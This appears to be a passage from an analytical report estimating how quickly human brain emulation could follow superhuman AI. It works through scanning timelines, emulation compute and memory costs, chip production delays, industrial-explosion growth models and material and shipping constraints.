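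Two to four months also seems short for testing an emulated mouse. Researchers could compare it with recordings of the same animal made before it died, but those can't show what the mouse would have learned afterwards. To test long-term learning, they would have to compare many emulations with many living mice. Observing three months of learning in living mice would take three months, although those experiments could start before the emulations were ready.

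### Sooner, later or never

The recent history of connectomics is the best evidence that emulation could come sooner than most experts expect. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein codes and PATHFINDER. But this progress has been in mapping the wiring, and there has been no comparable progress in learning the rules.

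A superhuman AI might also find a way to scan the brain without slicing it. If Cotra is right that molecular nanotechnology could follow within a year or two, tiny machines might measure neurons from the inside. But the machines would save time only if they were ready before the microscopes.

Nearly everyone expects human brain emulation to be a long way off without superhuman AI. Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, but he thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. That emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of one person. The Allen Institute also expects it to take decades. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median guess for a human emulation was around 2125.

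These dates don't directly contradict an estimate of one or two years after superhuman AI, because they are mostly based on human researchers working with much smaller budgets. Schons doubts that AI would change them much, since faster thinking in some steps may not speed up a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Amodei's doubt that uploading would arrive within 5 to 10 years conflicts more clearly with the estimate, because he assumes very powerful AI.

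Some people think a computer will never be able to simulate a human brain. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis said in 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineering could reproduce it. The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Few neuroscientists accept Penrose's argument. The fly model's success at predicting feeding and grooming is slight evidence against both claims, though these behaviors are nothing like human understanding.

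A more practical worry is that preserved tissue might not contain everything an emulation needs. About 70% of the neuroscientists in the survey thought that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and their strengths, which a good enough scan should capture. If they are wrong, AI could read every synapse perfectly and still not recover the person's memories. Researchers could test this by training a fly to avoid a smell, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation avoids the smell too, but nobody has done so yet.

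## Hardware for simulating brains and worlds

Even with a complete scan and the rules by which neurons work, researchers would need a computer to run the emulation. How powerful it must be depends on how much biological detail the model has to include, and nobody knows how much is enough. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this range by working through two example models. Most later estimates start from the more detailed one.

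### The arithmetic for one brain

The detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the electric currents in each. Its synapses can strengthen or weaken briefly after use, but the model can't form lasting memories. The computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which also contains the estimate of 7 to 20 months for emulation after superhuman AI, applies this model to a human brain. Each synapse takes about eight operations per update:

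170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates a second ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

The 86 billion neurons account for only about 2% of the total. An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second, so running the emulation in real time would take about 209,000 chips.

The H100's advertised speed for AI is about 15 times what it could reach on a brain model, because the advertised figure is for multiplying dense grids of numbers and brain wiring is too sparse and irregular for that. Judged by its AI rating, xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s would be seven times as fast as an emulation requires, but on a brain model it could reach only about half the required speed.

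Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse's data 10,000 times a second, it has to move 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips, or close to a million if they could reuse most of the data they read.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates have no signal to process. Between signals, the state of a synapse fades along a known curve. A program can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate in a single step how far the state has faded, which takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

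The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons change continuously and the program can't skip them. Simulating them takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so even if the synapses required none, the total would fall only 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude, which isn't possible for a human brain in this model. In practice, chips also lose time collecting scattered synapses from memory and sending signals to one another. The 2026 estimate allows for a 10- to 50-fold saving.

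Adding long-term learning would roughly double the arithmetic, while using shorter, less precise numbers would roughly halve the time it takes. These two changes cancel out, so a 25-fold saving from skipping idle synapses leaves enough arithmetic for about 8,400 chips. (The estimate's appendix gives 5,000, but it seems to count the gain from shorter numbers twice.)

### Why memory becomes the limit

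A simulation can skip the arithmetic for an idle synapse, but it still has to keep that synapse in memory. With the extra information needed for long-term learning, each synapse takes up about 32 bytes, or 5.4 petabytes (5.4 million gigabytes) for the whole brain. Storing the values at lower precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the brain takes several times as many chips as doing the arithmetic.

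The published estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation. Yet the same analysis gives the memory requirement as 3 to 5 petabytes, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The appendix explains most of the gap:

| Assumption | Memory | Chips at 80 gigabytes each | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse, with full precision for learning | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | Outside the range |
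| Keep every synapse, with shorter numbers throughout | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 |
| Delete some of the weakest synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Delete most of the weakest synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The rest of the difference is rounding, so the lower figures depend on deleting synapses, perhaps 50–90% of them. Nobody has tested what that would do to a detailed brain model. Assuming that synapses can be deleted is especially risky if the aim is to reproduce a particular person, whose memories might depend partly on weak connections. A safer estimate is 44,000 to 56,000 H100s.

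Newer chips help mainly because they have more memory. About 12,000 of the 288-gigabyte chips that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference would hold 3.5 petabytes.

More biological detail could make arithmetic the limit again. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. With 500 compartments each, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which the program couldn't skip. That would take about 230,000 H100s, even with the shorter numbers.

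All these figures are for copying how the brain works, and matching what it can do might take far less computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's computing at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, but only as a unit of comparison, not as the speed at which a computer could reproduce a mind. Researchers might train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. It could probably learn to predict the next few seconds of behaviour, but learning how a person changes over years would be much harder. The network would probably count as a simulation, not an emulation.

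### How fast an emulation could think

At $2 per chip-hour, 44,000 H100s would cost $88,000 an hour. Running the emulation faster than a living brain would lower the price per hour of thought, but its speed is limited because every chip must finish each 0.1-millisecond step and exchange signals with the others before any chip can start the next.

With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds of arithmetic per step. That fits within the 20 microseconds available per step at five times human speed, but not the 10 microseconds available at ten times. With 44,000 chips, the arithmetic would take about 5 microseconds per step, so ten times human speed might be possible.

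Adding chips eventually stops making a brain emulation faster. At 100 times human speed, each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a fast network. An emulation on today's hardware would therefore be hard to run at the 10 to 100 times human speed at which Amodei assumes AI could work. A different kind of chip or a model with longer steps might avoid the problem.

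### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node is a separate computer with 608 processor cores.

The team used brain scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small regions and estimate how strongly they connect. Within the limits set by these estimates, the program drew the individual connections at random. The neurons were simple units that added up their inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. The synapses couldn't learn, because the team judged the biological evidence too weak to set learning rules for a whole brain.

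In the largest brain simulation, Feng and colleagues also found a way around the memory problem. Because the connections were random, the program could regenerate each one from a short code whenever a neuron fired, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. The method wouldn't work for a real person's brain, because a lifetime of experience has shaped the wiring and no short code can regenerate it. Memory therefore still limits an emulation.

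The machine reached 24 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, only about 1% of its theoretical peak, largely because the processors spent much of their time waiting for data. But quadrupling the number of nodes, from 4,608 to 18,432, made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times as fast.

The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a 2025 project that simulated fewer neurons in more detail. The team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, using neurons with realistic branches and electrical properties. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of small patches from 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. The table compares both simulations with a human-scale one from 2024.

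| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | No headline figure | Learning, real wiring, neuron shapes |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 AI chips | 1/120 of real time | Individually stored synapses, neuron shapes |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | About 1/32 of real time | Learning, most brain chemistry |
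| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 AI chips | About 1/15 of real time | Most of each area, neuron shapes |

CerebroSim's main results are its arithmetic rate and how well it scales, not its speed relative to a living brain. The other three all ran much slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues also project that their program could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. They based this projection on building small portions of such networks, not on running one.

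None of these simulations emulates an individual brain. They are good evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons, but weak evidence about how much computation an accurate model would need, because they leave out the features that would make one demanding to run.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips are designed to avoid waiting for data. They put small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which work only when a signal arrives. The largest American system, Intel's Hala Point, has 1,152 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Sandia National Laboratories, which received it in 2024, gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel says it can run that many neurons at up to 20 times the speed of a human brain.

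Seventy-five Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330 of them, or 1.5 million chips. At Intel's maximum of 2.6 kilowatts per Hala Point, they would use about 3.5 megawatts. The 44,000 H100s would use about 56 megawatts, including the rest of their servers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the neurons on the Intel chips are usually much simpler than five-compartment neurons.

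The wiring of real brains also fits poorly on these chips. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), researchers fitted the fruit fly brain's roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections onto 12 of Intel's chips. Those chips can nominally hold more than a billion connections, so the fly's brain used only about 4% of their capacity. Some neurons have far more connections than one processor can easily hold. If a human brain fitted equally badly, it would need tens of millions of chips.

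China has built a system similar in size to Hala Point. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, describes Darwin Monkey, a Zhejiang University machine that simulates about two billion neurons using roughly as much power as a household. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports on a Peking University chip that stores data and calculates in the same memory array. The 478-fold figure is the best case, compared with Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Such chips could eventually make emulations much cheaper to run, though manufacturers would first have to produce far more of them.

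### Simulating a world

A simulated world needs an environment as well as brains. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the brains would be the expensive part. The computer wouldn't have to track every atom, only fill in enough detail that the people inside noticed nothing wrong. He estimated the cost of simulating every human who has ever lived:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

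Bostrom estimated the total at roughly 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. Multiplying his figures gives about ten times as much, but that makes little difference to his argument. How much detail the brain model includes matters more. With the five-compartment model, updated in full at every step, the total would be about 2 × 10<sup>39</sup>.

He then compared this with a computer the mass of a large planet, which might do 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. By his estimate, it could simulate human history by using a millionth of its power for one second. The 10<sup>42</sup> figure assumes, in Bostrom's words, "already known nanotechnological designs", and one of his examples is Drexler's design for a sugar-cube-sized computer. Those designs exist only on paper, and building them would require atomically precise manufacturing on an enormous scale, a source of power and a way to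 remove the heat.

Existing hardware is far too slow for this. The 2026 emulation estimate uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. Even at their faster AI rating, these chips would take about 800 years to do 10<sup>33</sup> operations and 800,000 years to do 10<sup>36</sup>. A small simulated world with a few people is much more feasible, and would need little more computation than emulating those people.

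### From a chip design to a working data centre

The first emulation would need about 0.1% of that forecast stock of chips, so it wouldn't have to wait for more to be made if the owners were willing to divert that share from running AI. Running thousands of emulations would require more chips, which would take time to make.

To make a new AI chip, engineers decide what it should do, describe its circuits in code and turn the code into a physical layout. They send the layout to a factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, where lithography machines project the pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For the finest layers, the factory uses machines that produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these extreme ultraviolet machines, and it ships around 50 a year.

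Exposing one layer takes less than a minute, but a finished wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, including coating, etching and cleaning. Meanwhile, other factories make the memory, stack it in layers and connect the layers with vertical wires. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring. Typical times are:

| Step | Usual time | What takes the time |
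|---|---|---|
| Design | 2–3 years | Planning, layout and checking |
| Trial chips | 6–12 months | Making the first batch, testing it and correcting mistakes |
| Fabrication | 3–5 months | More than a thousand steps in sequence |
| Memory, made in parallel | About 6 months | Making, stacking and testing the layers |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | Joining processor and memory |
| Installation | 1–3 months | Assembling servers and connecting them |
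| Data centre, built in parallel | 1–3 years | Construction and electricity supply |

These times assume the factories already exist. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Delivery of a lithography machine can take more than a year.

Data centres can be built much faster when builders don't have to wait for a new building or grid connection. xAI got the first 100,000 chips of Colossus running in 122 days by using an empty factory and temporary gas turbines. A new grid connection often takes several years, and by 2025 the makers of large gas turbines had order backlogs lasting until near the end of the decade.

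The main bottleneck was packaging in 2023 and 2024, and has probably been memory since late 2025. The memory maker Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, and that it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. New memory factories take years to build. The shortage is bad for brain emulation, which needs memory more than arithmetic.

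Even so, supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold so far, had risen 4.6-fold in a year, mostly because of newer chips. Running agents depends heavily on memory, as emulation does, so the second figure may be the better guide for emulation. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

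Over the longer term, memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 20 years later. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. Peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. A forecast based on arithmetic alone would therefore probably underestimate the cost of brain emulation.

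### What AI has shortened in chip design

The clearest measured example of AI saving time is floorplanning, in which engineers decide where to put the large blocks of a chip. A good floorplan keeps the wires short without crowding them. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their AI system, later named AlphaChip, could produce a floorplan in under six hours that was as good as or better than one that took engineers months. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI chips. For the Trillium chip, it placed 25 blocks, and its layout used 6.2% less wire than the one by human experts.

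Other researchers questioned how much of this was due to AI. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that older optimisation methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the team hadn't trained the system on earlier chips first, as Google does. The method's use in real products shows that it works, but the size of its advantage over good conventional software is less certain.

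Floorplanning is a small part of the schedule. If AI saves three months in a process that takes almost four years from first plans to installed chips, the process takes about 7% less time. AI can probably save more time by checking the design for mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only 14% of projects had a first chip that worked well enough to go into production. The rest needed at least one more version, and each new version can add several months in the factory. Finding these mistakes is largely software work, where AI is already strong.

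Suppose AI reduced the design stage from 30 months to one and made the first chip work every time. The trial stage might fall only from nine months to five, because the factory would still have to make a batch and engineers would have to test it. Production, packaging and installation would still take eight months. A new generation would then take 14 months instead of 47, about 3.4 times as fast. To go much faster, engineers would have to find a quicker way of making chips.

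### Three loops that could speed each other up

Better chips can run better AI, which might then design even better chips. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide this process into three feedback loops. For each loop, they estimate the delay, the chance that it could keep accelerating on its own, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

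| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves AI algorithms and training data | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to update factories and make chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

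A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because the improved AI then supplies enough effort to make the next doubling faster. For chips, Forethought finds that each doubling of all research spending has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. This is well above the threshold, but the spending paid for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. If AI increases only the researchers' work, the effect will be smaller, as Jones's model also implies. The percentages also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

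The software loop would probably start first, because its work is entirely digital and its delays are shortest, but it would do the least for emulation hardware. The 12 orders of magnitude come mainly from AI learning more efficiently. About five come from AI learning with as little computing as a person does, and the other seven are a very uncertain guess about how much further AI could go. An emulation can't use these savings, because it has to reproduce the brain it copies, inefficiencies included. Better software could still help it skip idle synapses and compress memory, but the known savings there are much smaller.

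The chip technology loop matters more. Its six orders of magnitude are the distance to a physical limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, and only about two of them seem reachable with current kinds of chip. The rest might require something like the atomic-scale devices that Cowie and colleagues hope to make. The estimate also covers only arithmetic, and memory might not improve as much.

The chip production loop has the longest delay but needs the fewest new ideas, since robots would mostly be making more of what already exists. Energy limits how far it can grow. Growth of five orders of magnitude would use roughly all the energy people could capture on Earth, and capturing all of the sun's output would allow another nine orders of magnitude.

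Better chips and more of them could together raise the world's computing power by about 11 orders of magnitude on Earth alone. At a steady growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would take about 28 years. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would be about 19 orders of magnitude more powerful than all of today's AI chips combined, even counting those chips at their AI rating. Reaching that level would require almost all the growth that Forethought considers possible for chips, including the use of most of the sun's energy.

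## Materials, factories and shipping

Growth on that scale would take enormous numbers of new factories, mines and power stations. Smaller goals also depend on equipment that hardly exists yet, such as the tens of thousands of microscopes needed to scan a human brain quickly. Even if AI had finished every design, progress would depend on how fast people and robots could build more of the equipment, and how long it took to make and move materials and prototypes.

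### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An economy in which robots build more robots could grow much faster than one that relies on human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human labour. Manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them on each task and reorganises the factory around them.
2. Robots take over the physical work, including the work of making more robots and factories.
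3. Nanotechnology takes over from ordinary robots, because very small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing all workers up to the level of the best workers would roughly double output, running every firm like the best firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The last estimate looks optimistic, because twice as many workers would need more machines or longer shifts. But this stage doesn't require new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at planning.

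For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a stock of robots and factories would take to double. One method compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. They give these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but they must mean trillions. Opportimes (2026), a business news site, reports official data that put the value added at $2.65 trillion in 2022. NIST, the US standards agency, gives $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices. The slip doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only the ratio:

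5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

Davidson and Hadshar then assume that better management by AI would make this two to four times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

Their second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Adding the cost of new factories, and of building them quickly, brings the estimate back to about a year. The appendix is less definite and ends with a suggestion of "a few years".

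Both methods also assume that all output goes into growth. In the comments on an online version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors notes that people now consume about 80% of output. If they kept doing so, each doubling would take five times as long.

Growth could speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. In comparable industries, costs have typically halved with every one to five doublings of production. Suppose the stock of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take 18 months. After about six years, there would be two million times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every three days. But nobody knows whether costs would keep falling for that long, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single type of factory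 or machine whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

They cite fruit flies as evidence that doubling in days is physically possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but they chose flies because flies have brains and can respond to their surroundings. Flies still can't follow instructions or build a lathe. On the other hand, engineers might do better than evolution, as the same author conceded in the comments, so flies don't set a firm limit in either direction.

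Energy sets a more concrete limit on how fast factories could multiply. Another commenter points out that today's solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them. A factory powered only by such panels couldn't double any faster than that. Others reply that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The limit therefore applies to current panels, and AI would have to help invent much better ones to get past it.

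### How fast an economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a more careful method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with companion tables that list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Together, the tables make it possible to calculate the fastest rate at which all this equipment could reproduce itself.

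A simple example is an economy with only two industries, steel and machine-building. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel or build two more machines, each of which takes 5 tonnes of steel. If the economy starts with 100 machines, it grows fastest by using 50 for each job. The first 50 make 500 tonnes of steel, the other 50 turn it into 100 new machines, and the economy doubles in a year.

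If 80 machines made steel instead, the other 20 could build only 40 new machines, and 600 tonnes of steel would be left over. The economy would grow by 40%, even though each machine would be as productive as before. An economy that makes the wrong mix of goods therefore has to change that mix before it can grow at full speed.

The example also shows what happens when a raw material gets harder to extract. If poorer ore meant that a machine could make only 5 tonnes of steel a year, the best plan would be to put two-thirds of the machines on steel. Steelmaking would be half as productive, but growth would fall by only a third, from 100% to 67%, because machine-building would be as productive as before.

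Binder does this calculation for 398 industries. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job but that no other technology improves. His longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), starts with free labour and adds the other costs one at a time. The figures in the table are for factories that stop only for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
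|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate. In this model, robots cost $30,000 each and barely slow growth. Consumption slows growth the most, and how much people would choose to consume is also the hardest part to predict.

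Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing more, and the loss is greater when the economy is growing faster. Builders add materials gradually, so Binder takes the average delay to be about half the construction time. The table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the average delay were two years for buildings and zero for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. The economy would still double in 17 months, so slow construction would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

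These rates apply only once the economy is making the right mix of goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the US economy now makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation, and only two more to double again. The slow start matters much more than the eventual growth rate for Cotra's forecast of nanotechnology within a year or two.

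In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo objects that these calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument is good for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but weaker for neurosurgery or repairing electron microscopes, which take years to learn.

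The tables are also too coarse to show how fast production of a particular instrument could grow. They have only 398 categories, so a category's output could double while one specialised lens or detector within it remained scarce.

### Whether metals would run short

A much larger economy would need far more metal, and it would have to come from poorer ore. The table shows Binder's estimates of how much equipment miners would need per tonne of metal, compared with today.

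| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 times | 4 times | 7 times |
| Iridium | 1.7 times | 4 times | 7 times |

Copper is probably the most important constraint. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would work ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock rather than in separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, although the wires would need about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area.

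Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, is harder to replace. It occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted and perhaps throw most of it away.

Even so, mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate by just 0.02 a year. Energy affects growth much more. Oil might support one doubling of the world's buildings and machines, but not a fivefold increase. Before accounting for delays, switching entirely to solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 prices would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months.

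### How fast factories could make more robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. They assume that people still run the factories and leave out the effect of robots building more robots.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them, and output was doubling every ten months. The robotic arm industry is much older, and its output was doubling about every eight years.

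Denain and Rivière then look at sudden jumps in demand for other goods. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Production of synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells grew 1.7-fold a year. From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière conclude that a similar shock could cut the doubling time for established kinds of robot to 10–16 months.

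Building the factories would be the first delay. With unlimited money, this might take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in those Western countries would be quicker, taking six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Parts would be the next problem. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but humanoids also need reducers, precision gearboxes that make a motor turn more slowly and with more force. Suppliers make about three million of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six. Even if nobody else bought any, factories could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

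If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They expect production to reach about 200,000 a year before the jump, so the plausible range means doubling every six to eight months. This is faster than the whole economy could double in Binder's analysis, but the two results are compatible because a small industry can draw workers, steel and factory space from larger ones.

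Microscope makers could borrow from other industries in the same way. If their output started at 300 a year and grew as fast as wartime fighter production, they would take just over five years to deliver the 96,000 microscopes that the fastest schedule for human brain emulation requires. The 16,000 needed for a year-long scan would take more than three years. Superhuman AI managers might expand production faster than wartime governments did, and a project could order microscopes before it knew how to use them. But without early orders, an emulation seven months after superhuman AI looks very unlikely.

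### Rare materials and single suppliers

Brain implants and atomic probes need very little material, so for them access matters more than the world's total supply.

Some implants have electrodes coated with iridium oxide, which passes current into tissue well. The world produces only seven to eight tonnes of iridium a year, according to Binder, and South Africa mines more than 80% of it. If each implant used a tenth of a gram, which is probably far too high, a million implants would need 100 kilograms. That is a little over 1% of annual production, and a manufacturer could easily store several years' supply.

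Mechanosynthesis needs very little germanium. Each of CBN's molecular tools contains one germanium atom, so the 88 million tools for a 100-nanometre diamond cube would contain about a hundredth of a trillionth of a gram. China refines around 60% of the world's germanium and has required export licences for it since 2023. It banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. Such a ban could hurt companies that make infrared lenses from germanium, but it would hardly affect a laboratory that already had a few grams.

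Helium is a more serious problem, because laboratories use it to cool microscopes to 4 kelvin and it escapes unless they recapture it. The United States and Qatar produce about three-quarters of the world's supply. Laboratories can install recycling equipment or do some of their work at 77 kelvin, as Blue and colleagues did.

Export controls can very quickly affect factories that buy in bulk and keep little in stock. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export dysprosium and six other rare-earth metals. By May, Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. Robots use the same kinds of magnet, so similar controls could interrupt the start of an industrial explosion.

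Specialised machines may be harder to replace than metals. Only the German company Zeiss makes the 91-beam electron microscopes used for the fastest brain scans. A rival could use AI to design its own, but would still have to build prototypes and find suppliers for the electron optics. Stockpiling doesn't help much, because laboratories can only store microscopes that have already been built.

### Freight and customs

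An air courier can usually carry a small parcel between continents in two to five days, and ordinary air freight takes about a week. A container ship from Shanghai takes two to three weeks to reach Los Angeles and four to six weeks to reach Rotterdam, depending on whether it goes through the Suez Canal or around Africa. Sea freight is much cheaper for steel and factory machinery, but a laboratory would nearly always send a prototype implant or probe by air.

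Routine customs checks take from a few hours to a few days, but export licences can take far longer. Chinese law gives officials 45 working days to decide on an application, and the US process can take up to 90 days. For a controlled part, the paperwork may take ten times as long as the flight. AI could fill in the forms instantly, but approvals would be faster only if governments chose to speed them up.

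Fragile and cold goods add other delays. Engineers may spend weeks installing a large electron microscope and checking that the journey hasn't knocked it out of alignment. Frozen tissue can travel on dry ice, which lasts several days before someone has to top it up. Liquid helium slowly boils away even in an insulated container, so suppliers usually have to deliver it within about six weeks. Chemically fixed brain tissue is easier to ship because it doesn't have to stay frozen.

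### Ten prototypes in a row

Suppose a team needs ten versions of a new probe, and each version depends on what the team learned from the last. Each version takes one week to design, ten to fabricate, one to deliver and two to test, so the project takes 140 weeks.

If AI makes design instant, the team saves ten weeks, or 7% of the total. Having a courier deliver each prototype in a day saves about nine more. Together these changes still leave about 121 weeks, because fabrication alone takes 100. Cutting fabrication from ten weeks to five per prototype would save 50 weeks, five times as much as instant design.

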